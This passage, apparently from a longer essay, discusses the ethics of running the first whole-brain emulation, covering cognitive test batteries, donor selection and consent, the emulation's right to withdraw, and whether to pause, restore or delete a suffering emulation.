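These tests reveal more than network statistics do because they require many parts of the brain to work together. For the same reason, they need someone who is awake, understands the instructions and wants to follow them. An emulation in pain might do badly on all of them, and the scores alone wouldn't show why.

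Linssen and Koene would compare the emulation with the donor's own profile across the tests. Suppose a donor takes a memory test five times before the scan and scores 80, 84, 78, 82 and 81. The average is 81 and the standard deviation about 2.2. If the emulation scores 70, it is about five standard deviations below the donor's average, even if 70 is normal for the population. The emulation might remember the earlier answers, so it would need a new version of the test.

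Large test batteries produce false alarms. If an accurate emulation has a 5% chance of an abnormal score on each of 30 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79%. Stopping after any abnormal score would therefore end most runs of accurate emulations. But dismissing a few abnormal scores as chance could mean missing a real problem, so the team should decide before the run which combinations of scores would end it.

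Linssen and Koene also want researchers to check the tests themselves. A reliable test gives consistent results, for example between its two halves, and some tests can detect people who exaggerate or answer carelessly. They also suggest comparing versions of the model with different settings. If smaller time steps changed the scores, the original steps were probably too large. However, each comparison that uses cognitive tests would require waking another version of the person.

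Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient". Nobody knows which tests overlap or what scores would be good enough. Even if the model were perfect, uploading might also change someone's personality, needs and goals, because they would no longer have a biological body. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first battery immediately after the upload to reduce this effect, but that conflicts with waking the emulation for only a few seconds at first. The team could do the short runs, then restore the original state and begin the full battery, but it would have to decide what it owed to the person in the short runs.

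### Who should go first?

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, recommend volunteers between 21 and 65 who fully understand the risks. They would exclude people with significant brain injuries, dementia or certain psychiatric disorders, people convicted of violent crimes, and anyone on the research team or closely related to someone on it. Relatives and staff might feel pressure to volunteer, and the researchers might find it hard to stay objective about them. After written tests, the remaining candidates would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, giving the candidates time to change their minds.

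Some of these recommendations would make faults easier to notice. Feygin and colleagues want someone who can recognise and describe their own feelings, and such a person would give more useful answers in a ten-second run. A donor with a stable mood and no long-term pain would also help, because any despair or pain in the emulation would then be more suspicious. Feygin and colleagues also favour kind people, and would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at the same time, partly because they worry that an emulation could become superintelligent.

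Their plan also assumes the donor may live on after the upload, and they discuss lifelong support for someone whose private memories others can read. But the scan destroys the brain, so the first donor would have to be dead. A healthy 40-year-old could sign up but might not die for another 50 years. The people available sooner would mostly be old or seriously ill, and many would fall outside the proposed age limit or have diseases that affect the brain.

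Patients with electrodes in their brains could provide recordings of some of their neurons, but most of these patients have epilepsy. For a first run, I would choose a donor without epilepsy, even without such recordings, because seizures are among the faults the team most needs to recognise.

### What a donor can agree to

A donor can agree in advance to the scan, the order of the tests, who may read their memories, how many copies anyone may make and which signs of distress should end the run. The donor can also say what should happen if the emulation can't communicate. Feygin and colleagues would consider asking close relatives for consent as well, because the donor's memories include the relatives' private lives.

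The donor can't know all the risks. Feygin and colleagues compare the choice to donating DNA to the Human Genome Project, whose donors couldn't later remove their sequences from the public database. They ask whether a contract would legally bind an emulation that had no part in signing it, but don't answer.

The donor's consent can allow a run to begin, but the emulation should still be free to withdraw, whether or not it is the same person as the donor. If it is a different person, it never signed the consent form. Even if it is the same person, medical research generally lets participants withdraw after signing.

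Withdrawing from testing is harder for an emulation than for a patient, who can go home. An emulation that refuses more tests still needs someone to run its computer. It might want to live without being tested, to be paused until the technology improves, or to die. An offer to stop means little if deletion is the only way to stop, so the donor and the team would have to arrange and pay for each of these options before the first run.

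Asking the emulation whether it is all right is necessary but may not be enough. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival, one respondent points out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still express enthusiasm. The first donor would probably be an enthusiast, so the emulation might insist that everything was fine because it badly wanted the project to succeed. An independent doctor with the power to stop the run would be some protection.

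### Pausing, restoring and deleting

Pausing is the safest response to most problems because it ends any pain immediately and leaves every other option open. If the computer stops between two steps and continues a year later, the emulated person doesn't experience the gap, although their family will have aged. But if nobody ever restarts the emulation, the person loses as much future life as they would if it were deleted. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg asking whether people would store an emulation indefinitely when its life wasn't worth experiencing.

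Restoring an emulation to an earlier state can prevent the aftermath of suffering, such as a memory of drowning, but the suffering has still happened. In a forum post, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, the writer imagines scanning a man, torturing him and then restoring him to his earlier state, and is fairly sure that this is wrong. Restoration can therefore help the person who continues, but it shouldn't make a team less careful about causing pain.

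Going back to an earlier state also erases whatever happened since. After a ten-second run, this seems much like the forgetting that some sedatives cause. After a year, the emulation might have made friends and changed its mind about important things, all of which would be lost. The biostasis survey notes a view that identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting one branch of a person may sometimes be permissible as long as the memories persist. Even on that view, the team would have to act quickly or keep the new memories.

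Engineers would be tempted to repeat the painful seconds to find out what went wrong, but they could study a recording of the first run instead. That would largely avoid the question of whether an exact repetition adds more suffering, which Kent raises about repeated lives. If 86 billion neurons each fire seven times a second, they produce about six trillion spikes in ten seconds. At ten bytes per spike, storing them would take about 60 terabytes, which is affordable. The engineers would still need to run any repaired version, and that would be a new experience for someone.

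Deletion ends suffering permanently, but it can't be undone if the diagnosis was wrong. Linssen and Koene compare deletion to euthanasia when a suffering emulation asks an operator to end the run and destroy the backups. They expect operators and regulators to disagree about when to allow this. They also want clear rules on liability for defects from the upload and for damage from running a model for a long time with too little detail.

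The hardest case is an emulation that seems to be suffering and can't say what it wants. The team should pause it at once, then let the donor's instructions and an independent advocate guide what it does next. If the emulation has a realistic chance of repair, keeping it paused seems better than deleting it, because storage costs little and a paused emulation isn't in pain.
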